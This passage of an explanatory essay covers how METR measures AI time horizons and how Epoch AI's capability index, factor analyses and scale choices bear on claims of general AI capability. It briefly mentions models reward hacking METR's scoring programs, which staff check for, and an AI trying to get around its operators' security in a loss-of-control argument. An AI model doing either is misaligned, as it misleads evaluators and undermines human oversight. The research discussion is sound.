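METR does not use release dates to calculate the horizons. It plots the horizons against dates only afterwards, so the exponential growth on its well-known chart is an empirical finding, not an assumption of the method.

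### Building the tasks and timing people

The first suite had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems, supplied 97 tasks that take people from about a minute to about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended machine-learning research problems, each eight hours long. Kwa and colleagues wrote the other 66, which take people between 1 and 30 seconds, so that the suite could also measure models from before 2023. They wrote them all before seeing how any AI did on them.

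These examples, with the human times that Kwa and colleagues give, show the range:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
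| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips |

Each task comes with written instructions, any files needed to start, and a program that scores the result. Some programs award partial marks, so METR sets a threshold for success on those tasks. METR keeps most of the tasks private so that AI developers do not train on them, by accident or on purpose.

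METR measures how long the tasks take by paying people to do them. The first study used over 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

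METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. One very slow person raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. The geometric mean also suits METR's method, which is concerned more with doublings in task length than with differences in minutes.

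Failed attempts do not affect a task's length. In the first study, only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST tasks succeeded. Where METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking the task for errors. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in the later, 228-task suite have a length supplied by an expert in this way.

### Running the AI and fitting the curve

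METR then gives the same tasks to an AI model inside a scaffold. It uses a small, separate set of practice tasks to choose the scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main suite, with limits on time and the amount of text. Staff check for reward hacking, in which a model makes the scoring program record a success without doing the task as intended, and rescore runs where necessary. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

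The last step is a statistical fit. Nguyen and Fithian write METR's original equation as

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely and rises as success becomes more likely. METR fits *α* and *β* separately to each AI's successes and failures. Each doubling of the human time lowers the log-odds by *β*. An AI tends to succeed or fail at similar tasks together, so METR reduces the weight of large families of tasks, such as a set of crossword puzzles.

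At the 50% horizon the log-odds are zero, so log₂ *H*₅₀ = *α*/*β*. Substituting this into the equation gives

*p*(*t*) = σ(*β*(log₂ *H*₅₀ − log₂ *t*))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. In fact this is the ECI's equation with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Because METR takes difficulty from human working time rather than from AI models' scores, its scale has a unit that people can understand. The disadvantage is that METR can use only tasks for which somebody has measured or estimated a human time.

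The slope also differs, because the ECI fits one for each benchmark and METR's original equation fits one for each AI. Two models' METR curves can therefore cross, so one model can have the longer horizon at 50% reliability and the shorter one at 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on LessWrong, lists the records just before GPT-5. Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes, but o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the longest 80% horizon, at 20 minutes. So anyone who uses horizons to compare models' capability also has to state the required reliability.

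### A worked example: GPT-5

GPT-5's horizons from August 2025 illustrate the calculation well, though they are much shorter than those of current models. tdo gives them as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, and these two points are enough to recover the whole curve.

At 25 minutes the success rate is 80%, so the log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.386. The distance between the two horizons is log₂(137/25), or about 2.45 doublings. The slope is therefore

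*β* = 1.386 / 2.45 ≈ 0.565

An eight-hour task is 480 minutes long, which is log₂(480/137) ≈ 1.81 doublings beyond the 50% horizon. The log-odds there are −0.565 × 1.81 ≈ −1.02, and σ(−1.02) is about 0.26. The curve thus predicts that GPT-5 would succeed at about 26% of attempts at eight-hour tasks. The same sum for other lengths gives:

| Human time | Predicted success rate for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
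| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

GPT-5's success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. It has a reasonable chance of completing tasks several times longer than its 50% horizon, and it fails at some that are much shorter. The curve reaches a 99% success rate only for tasks of about 29 seconds.

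METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and time. A few broken tasks could also change the result a lot. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. In the first study, the 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as the 50% ones.

### What a horizon of two hours does not mean

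The hours in a two-hour horizon measure how difficult a task is for a person, not how long the AI can work by itself. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because the agents often write the code in one go and look up less.

An AI with a time horizon of two hours can sometimes complete longer tasks. GPT-5's curve, for example, gives it about a one in four chance of completing an eight-hour task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* wrongly describes a model's time horizon as based on the longest task the model can complete.

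An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours cannot do every task that takes a person two hours, even half of the time. METR's tasks are mostly technical, and horizons in other fields can be very different. Success rates also vary among METR's own tasks of similar length. When METR looked at GPT-5's runs on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it found that the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The outcome was therefore close to certain for many individual tasks, and the 50% reflects METR's uncertainty about which kind of task comes up.

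The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR has in mind work like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could work on them at once.

Perhaps the most important qualification is that METR times people who know the field but not the particular project, so their times resemble those of a new employee or a freelance contractor. On a small set of real repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a task that METR would count as two hours long might take an insider between 7 and 24 minutes. An argument about loss of control has to account for this difference, because an AI that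 tried to get around its operators' security would be up against people who already knew the system.

### The horizon of METR's human testers

METR can also score people the way it scores AI models, by counting their failures as well as their successes. By this measure, its own human testers have a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though the suite contains tasks that take people eight hours. This is possible because METR bases a task's length only on the people who succeeded at it. If one tester in four finishes a task and takes eight hours, METR records an eight-hour task, and the other three testers' failures lower the human horizon.

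METR thinks the human figure is too low, because people can fail a task without lacking the skill for it. Taken literally, these numbers would mean that GPT-5 had overtaken skilled professionals by August 2025. The testers also worked under demanding conditions, starting each task without preparation and under instructions to be quick. Before using the tasks, METR confirmed that someone could complete each of the 170 from the instructions given, although its own staff made many of those attempts.

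*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. This is presumably because a task that many people fail then counts as longer than the times from successful attempts suggest.

So no particular number of hours on this scale marks human level or superintelligence. A horizon of eight hours does not make an AI the equal of a person who works eight hours a day. A horizon can grow without limit, but only by covering tasks that take humans longer. The scale also has trouble with tasks that no human can do, because they have no human completion time. METR's chart would not show that an AI could do such tasks unless somebody guessed how long a person would need.

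### From 170 tasks to 228

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 leading models released between 2019 and early 2025. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attributed the improvement mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, and to improved reasoning and tool use. Extrapolating the trend, they predicted a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

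Newer models soon reached the top of the suite's range, where there were few tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15, and revised another 53. The number of tasks estimated to take at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR had human completion times for only five of these and used estimates for the rest.

Existing models got new horizons even though the models themselves had not changed:

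| Model | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

METR regards most of these changes as unsurprising given the uncertainty. It calculates confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and runs and recalculating the horizon. GPT-5's original interval ran from 68 to 281 minutes, which includes the new value. Part of the change came from new software for running the tests. On the original tasks alone, the new software reduced GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes. But METR attributes most of the change to the different tasks and to chance.

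Version 1.1 lowered the estimated horizons of old models and raised those of new ones, so growth looked faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on the original suite to 131 days on version 1.1, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had not retested the oldest models and used their original horizons in both calculations. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

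A doubling time therefore needs to be reported with its task suite and starting date. Differences between doubling times become large as they compound. A time horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold.

### Running out of long tasks

Models caught up with the larger suite within a few months, as Cotra (2026) describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By early March, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human times for many of them are guesses.

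The interval is so wide because the model fails too few of the tasks. To locate the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on both sides of that length, including a good number that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less. When a model solves most of those, its 50% point lies beyond nearly all of the data, and the result depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

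Small statistical decisions also matter more for recent models. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fit from producing extreme values. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. Ordinary benchmarks have the same saturation problem. A time horizon has no theoretical maximum, but METR can measure it only up to the length of the longest tasks it has built.

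### The November 2026 update

METR published its next major set of results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the new suite includes much longer tasks than before, and that models do worse on some new open-ended tasks that require judgement. Citing the news outlet The Information, Faisal gives the latest horizon as about one working week for recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, and the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

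The two figures fit the earlier results well. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon is now 48 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes, an increase of about 5.6 doublings. The two publications were 20 months apart, so the horizon doubled about every 3.6 months. On the original seven-month trend, it would have reached only about six hours.

The new doubling time of about 110 days lies between version 1.1's estimates of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. It is much shorter than the doubling time for the whole period since 2019, but it does not show that growth has accelerated further since January. If this pace continued, the time horizon would reach one month around the middle of 2027, whereas Kwa and colleagues expected that no earlier than late 2028.

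How far a time horizon of a working week can be trusted depends on where the human times come from. Faisal notes that most of them in the new suite are estimates, because timing several professionals on a task of many weeks would be slow and expensive. But the method was appealing because it used measured times. If experts consistently misjudge how long the longest tasks take, the error will affect the horizons of the newest models most. An error of a constant proportion would shift all of those horizons by the same factor without changing the doubling time, but an error that grew with task length would also distort the trend.

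### METR's own capability index

The November update also covers a second measure, the MCI, and has an appendix on how METR models it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives the full name as METR Capability Index. METR uses the MCI alongside Epoch AI's index to check whether progress has sped up or slowed down.

In a research note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich compared the MCI and the ECI with data that OpenAI had released about its base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet trained further. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 and give each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. METR estimates that the loss has fallen about four to ten times faster since the beginning of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Neither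 index shows a change of trend at that point, though one might expect both to have sped up, since a better base model should help on many tasks.

METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output, for instance when they reason at length before answering. Both indices let models use their output flexibly, so a model can score higher by using it better even if its base model has barely improved. If OpenAI's earlier progress came more from this skill and its recent progress more from better base models, the indices could have risen steadily throughout. Techkoll also quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who similarly observed that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability, as measured by the ECI and other metrics, but hardly changed the loss.

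This explanation is a hypothesis from a type of note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its research reports. If the hypothesis is right, the two indices agree partly because they share a testing condition, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a single underlying capability than it might seem.

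## Whether the scores measure one thing

Epoch AI presents the ECI as a single scale of "general capability", but the existence of the score is not evidence that general capability exists. The statistical fit that produces it would give every model a number even if the benchmarks had nothing in common, just as one can draw a best-fitting line through any cloud of points. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) distinguish scoring from measuring. The height of a column of mercury is only a score. People trust it as a temperature because they know how heat makes mercury expand, but nobody has a comparable account of how a capability produces a benchmark result.

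Evidence on whether benchmarks measure one thing has to come from the pattern of scores. If they do, models that do well on one benchmark should do well on others, even seemingly unrelated ones. A single number per model should also explain nearly all of this correlation, so that among models with the same number, skill at coding doesn't predict skill at mathematics. Finally, the pattern should hold for new kinds of tests and test-takers.

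### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the rest, and proposed that a single quantity, *g*, was responsible. Factor analysis is the statistical method for examining such proposals. In its simplest version, every model has some amount *F* of one hidden factor, and its score on benchmark *j* is

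*x*ⱼ = *λ*ⱼ*F* + *e*ⱼ

where the scores and *F* are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The loading *λ*ⱼ is the strength of the link between the benchmark and the factor. The error *e*ⱼ covers everything peculiar to that benchmark, such as an odd answer format. Nobody can observe *F*, but if the errors are unrelated, the factor is the only reason for two benchmarks to agree, and their correlation must be

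corr(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ) = *λ*ⱼ*λ*ₖ

In a one-factor model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 imply correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. If the last two benchmarks both test coding and correlate at 0.9 instead, one factor cannot explain it, and the analyst adds another. Squaring a loading gives the share of a benchmark's variance that comes from the factor. Here the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, so the factor explains about 65% of the variance overall.

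Even random numbers contain accidental patterns, so an analyst needs a rule for when to stop adding factors. Under the usual rule, parallel analysis, the analyst generates random tables of the same size as the real one and keeps only the factors larger than those in the random tables. Some studies replace factor analysis with a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmarks that captures the most variation. This method does not separate out the errors *e*ⱼ, so its components absorb some noise.

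### The evidence for a general factor

Ryan Kearns reviews the early work in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The factors correlated with one another, and the analysis fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as expected with so few models. Ilić and Gignac (2024) took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They found one factor that had high loadings on every test and explained about 66% of the variance, and a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. They had hoped instead to find separate abilities like those in theories of human intelligence.

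More recent data give stronger evidence for a single factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Every loading was above 0.76, so the factor alone implies a correlation of at least 0.58 between any two benchmarks. In people, the first component of a set of mental tests typically explains 40% to 60%.

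In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed results on individual questions from more than 4,000 openly available models across six benchmarks. They compared six possible factor structures. To guard against overfitting, they tested how well each structure distinguished right answers from wrong ones in data not used to fit it, with 0.5 being guessing and 1 being perfect. One general factor scored 0.90, while a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark scored 0.95. Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark, also scored 0.95 but reproduced the correlations between questions much less well, so Hardy and colleagues chose the combination of general and specific factors. Under every structure, results on some questions were still more correlated than the factors could explain.

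Models that are good at one benchmark tend to be good at the others, and a single number captures most of that tendency. How much it captures depends on which tests and models are included. In a sample that runs from very weak to very strong models, scores on almost any two tests will be highly correlated, because the weak models fail both and the strong ones pass both.

### A factor across models and a faculty inside one

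Towns with more dentists also tend to have more bakeries and schools. A factor analysis of these counts would find one dominant factor, population. A town's score on this factor predicts its number of dentists quite well, but the factor describes how towns differ from one another, not a general capacity within each town for producing dentists and bakeries.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, makes the same distinction between psychometric *g*, which is a statistical regularity, and psychological *g*, which would be a real capacity that causes the regularity. Psychologists have long had ways to explain the regularity without such a capacity. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on many small abilities, so any two tests overlap and their scores correlate. In a more recent theory, mutualism, abilities that start out separate help each other grow. Truong and Koyejo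 describe network models, in which skills affect one another directly and a total score only summarises the state of the network. They add that data often cannot show which account is right.

A general factor can arise in further ways with AI models. Krakauer points out that models are not independent draws from a population, as the people in a psychological study roughly are. Developers build each model to improve on the last, train their models on overlapping internet text, and work to raise scores on known benchmarks. These practices would make scores rise together whether or not the models had a common inner capacity.

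Looking at one period at a time removes part of this effect. Krakauer did so for four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component explained 92% of the variance. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering, it explained 64%. Krakauer reads this as a sign of growing specialisation but concedes that the sample is too small to confirm it. Even unrelated scores from four models on four benchmarks would, on average, give a first component that explains roughly 60% of the variance. The 92% figure is harder to attribute to chance, and it shows that the general factor was not just a contrast between old and new models.

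### Is the factor just model size?

The obvious counterpart to population in AI is the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for this number.

The argument is based on the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 groups of puzzles from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. The models range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, and the puzzles include spotting sarcasm, working out dates and keeping track of shuffled objects. As expected, an ordinary factor analysis produced one factor that explained 72% of the variance the puzzles shared. The logarithm of model size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

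Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", which makes two changes. Each capability now depends on size, with some room for models to do better or worse than their size suggests:

capability = *w* × ln(number of parameters) + residual

Kearns also replaced the straight-line relation between capability and score with an S-curve, much like the ECI's, that starts at the score a model would get by guessing. After these changes the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The three factors make some sense. One covers counting and simple parsing, another covers reasoning and common-sense judgements, and the smallest covers many-step problems that mainly the largest models could solve.

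Adding size improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameters under two standard criteria. To test prediction, Kearns hid one group of puzzles at a time, estimated the models' capabilities from the other groups, and used the weaker 80% of scores on the hidden puzzles to predict the stronger 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method based on principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model beat the earlier method on 12 of the 19 groups, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.64).

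The general factor may still be real despite these results. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-curve but without size, and the dominant factor split in almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change of curve is enough to explain the split. The new factors can also correlate with each other, which leaves room for something general behind them. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each group of puzzles separately, the average correlation between groups fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so models that do better than others of the same size on one group still tend to do better on the rest.

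If larger models are more capable, a good measure of capability should track size, so a close link between the general factor and size would not show that the factor is merely a proxy for size. Children's heights also rise with age, but height is not a stand-in for age. Hardy and colleagues found that the relation between size and the general factor hardly changed across model types and submitters, whereas the relation between size and raw scores varied a great deal. We would expect this if the general factor were a cleaner measure than the raw scores, but also if it were purely a proxy for size.

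In all these leaderboard studies, many of the models are modified or merged copies of a few originals, so thousands of entries provide much less independent evidence than the same number of separately developed models would. The leaderboards also leave out the leading commercial models, which matter most in arguments about superintelligence.

### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the data behind the ECI, which do include those models. It covers benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first principal component explains about half of the variance. The benchmarks that contribute most to it all have positive weights of similar size, as one would expect if it reflected general capability.

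The second component is small, and parallel analysis puts it on the borderline of significance. Its largest weights, positive and negative, are easy to interpret:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work with software tools | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | +0.33 |
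| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

A model that scores high on this component is better at acting over many steps than its general capability would suggest, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which gave the component its name, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Many test scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled them in using the scores of the five most similar models. This probably makes the data look simpler than they are, since it assumes that models with similar scores on some tests have similar scores on the rest.

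Two models can have nearly equal ECI scores but different strengths. In the founding study of the ECI, GPT-4o scored 1.77 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81, a difference of about one point on the published index. On the second component, however, they are near opposite ends. That version of Sonnet is the second most Claude-like model in the data, and two later 2024 versions of GPT-4o are among the five least Claude-like. Sonnet is probably better at operating a computer and GPT-4o at understanding a video, so a claim such as "a model with an ECI of 130 can do this" could easily be true of only one of them.

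Epoch AI also uses the component to ask why there is a general dimension. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want models that do everything and developers work on each ability. Both worlds would produce roughly the same benchmark scores. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics, which Epoch AI counts as slight evidence for the contingent world.

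The difference matters to anyone using the index in place of "intelligence", because in the deep world a high score is evidence about skills nobody has tested, while in the contingent world it is evidence only about skills developers have worked on.

Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual test that models have not trained on and checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension. Haznitrama and colleagues did something close to this by adapting three tests that psychologists use on people. Across ten models, the combined score correlated strongly (0.86) with the average of eleven standard benchmarks. But one part of it, the image version of Raven's matrices, had a correlation of just 0.09 with that average. Raven's matrices are a classic measure of human reasoning in which the test-taker completes a grid of shapes. Both results come from at most ten models, so the true correlation for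 the matrices could be moderate in either direction. The results are consistent with a general dimension that covers most text tests but extends much less reliably to pictures.

### Putting people on the scale

The ECI includes only AI models, and a single scale fits much worse when people are added. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI's grid puzzles and on VPCT, but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models do the opposite. The ECI's equation cannot produce both patterns. If a person's capability *C* is higher than a model's, *α*(*C* − *D*) is higher for the person on every benchmark, whatever its slope *α* and difficulty *D*, so the person should do better on all of them.

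A four-axis version of the index, from August 2026, gives each test-taker four abilities and each benchmark four weights. The weighted sum of abilities takes the place of *C* in the S-curve, so a benchmark that puts most of its weight on one ability can rank test-takers quite differently from a benchmark that relies on another. The test-takers include nine human reference levels, from an average person to a committee of experts. The axes get their names from the benchmarks that depend on them most:

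| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, VPCT | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human level |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-bench Pro | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Older question-answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, as nobody has run these tests on them |

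These comparisons predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best models probably score higher now. Much of the lead in science also comes from broad recall. On one test of chemistry knowledge, the best model scores 81% and chemistry experts score 43%, but the higher score does not make the model a better chemist.

Four axes predict left-out scores far better than one does, but the number four isn't special. Only 6% of the results table is filled in, and without extra assumptions, repeated fits produced different axes. The final version assumes that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the last. Even so, four of its ten runs put the human levels in different places, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence.

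It is safer to conclude that more than one dimension is needed, because that follows from the opposite rankings on ARC-AGI and GPQA. Using one number to compare AI models with each other loses a modest amount of information, but using it to compare models with people loses so much that the question of whether a model is "above human level" has no single answer. Haznitrama and colleagues saw a similar mismatch within a single task, a search for tokens hidden in boxes. People failed mostly because they forgot which boxes they had opened, and they scored about 98% once they could see a record of their moves. The models always had that record, but several still scored near zero on the harder image version.

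### Whether capability scores agree with time horizons

Time horizons offer a further check because METR calculates them from different tasks and by a different method. If the ECI and the time horizon both reflect general capability, one should predict the other.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests this with the models for which both figures existed in 2025, about 26 of them. A random 60% of the models served to fit a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, and the other 40% served to check it. The line is

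horizon in minutes = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58)

with *C* on the founding study's own scale. It had an *R*² of 0.85, meaning that capability accounted for 85% of the variance in the log horizon. The same exercise with the GPQA Diamond benchmark alone gave 0.75, and the median for single benchmarks was 0.62, so combining benchmarks helped. On the published scale, the line implies that the horizon doubles with every 4.5 points of ECI.

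For four well-known models, the formula gives these horizons:

| Model | *C* | Horizon from the formula | METR's figure on its original suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes |

The estimates are all within a factor of about one and a half, though the data used to fit the line probably included some of these models. GPT-6 Astra is a better test because it came out long after the line was fitted. Its ECI has ranged from 166 to 169, for which the formula gives a horizon of 36 to 57 hours. The reported figure is about one working week. The methods behind both measures have changed since 2025, so the match is partly luck. Still, the line has stayed roughly accurate far beyond the range of the data used to fit it.

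The simplest reason the two measures might agree is that both rise steadily with release date, so each would predict the other fairly well even if they had nothing else in common.

Shared content is another possible explanation, since both measures draw on coding and hacking tasks. If it were the whole explanation, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software repairs, should have predicted horizons better than most benchmarks, but it did worse than a constant guess. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because few models had both a SWE-bench Verified score and a measured horizon. FrontierMath reached an *R*² of 0.97 with only about ten models, which mostly shows how erratic results from such small samples are.

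Shared training aims are harder to rule out. In Epoch AI's contingent world, developers have been working on mathematics, coding and long agentic tasks at the same time, and the two measures agree because progress in these areas has been similarly fast. The line would then reflect developers' priorities. It would be useful while those priorities lasted, but it would stop holding as soon as a company trained a model for long software projects and neglected the rest.

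Comparing models from the same period reduces the effect of time and gives some idea of how general the agreement is. In the founding study, o3 scored 2.51 and Claude Opus 4 scored 2.26, a gap of about six ECI points. By the formula, o3's horizon should be two and a half times as long as Claude Opus 4's, but the two models have the same 80% horizon in tdo's list of records. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also has a longer horizon than its capability score predicts, while o3 and GPT-5 have shorter ones on the original suite. "Claudiness" would predict differences in these directions, since METR's tasks reward acting over many steps. The two measures agree well on which generation of models is more capable, but much less well on how models of the same generation compare.

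## Whether equal steps on the scale mean equal gains

The ECI and METR's time horizon put successive generations of models in much the same order, yet they give very different impressions of how fast AI is improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the capability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year on the study's own scale (the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 0.67). That is a straight line, and each year's gain is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. But the study's formula for converting capability into a time horizon turns the same straight line into exponential growth, because adding 0.55 to *C* multiplies the horizon by

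exp(3.69 × 0.55) ≈ 7.6

For a model that starts at GPT-4's level and improves at this pace, the figures are:

| Years | *C* | ECI | Horizon from the formula | Horizon gained in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 125 | 4 minutes | |
| 1 | 2.15 | 138 | 29 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 151 | 3.6 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 164 | 28 hours | 24 hours |

The ECI rises by 13 points every year, while the yearly gain in the horizon grows from 25 minutes to 24 hours. People can therefore use the same models to argue that AI progress is steady, by citing the ECI, or explosive, by citing the horizon.

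### Why benchmark scores cannot choose the scale

Rankings cannot show whether equal steps on the scale mean equal gains, because any change of scale that preserves the order of the models leaves their rankings the same. The ECI uses more than rankings, since Epoch AI fits an equation to actual scores, but those scores determine the size of the gaps between models only after someone has chosen the form of the equation.

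Suppose we define new quantities *c* = *e*ᶜ, where the exponent is the capability *C*, and *d* in the same way from the difficulty *D*. The ECI's equation then becomes

σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)) = *c*^*α* / (*c*^*α* + *d*^*α*)

The new form uses the ratio of *c* to *d* where the old one used their difference, but it predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result could favour one form over the other. Epoch AI follows a convention of test theory in using differences. On the new scale, the best model's capability grows exponentially, by 73% a year.

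The equation also assumes that the S-curves of all benchmarks have the same shape and differ only in position and stretch, so a rise from 50% to 73% on a given benchmark counts as much as a rise from 73% to 88%. Lewis, whose August 2026 essay is the fullest treatment of the problem, points out that if each benchmark can have its own rising curve, the data determine only the order of the models.

Lewis also found that ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so the gaps between scores add little information beyond the ranking. Yet rank is a bad measure of how fast AI is improving, because a company that split one big upgrade into 100 small releases would climb 100 places instead of one.

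### Exponential inputs and linear gains

The choice of scale matters for a well-known objection to the intelligence explosion that Good described. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that exponential growth in inputs such as computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. If so, even very fast growth in inputs should lead to steady progress, not an explosion.

The data behind the ECI fit this description well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates capability to *F*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

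*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

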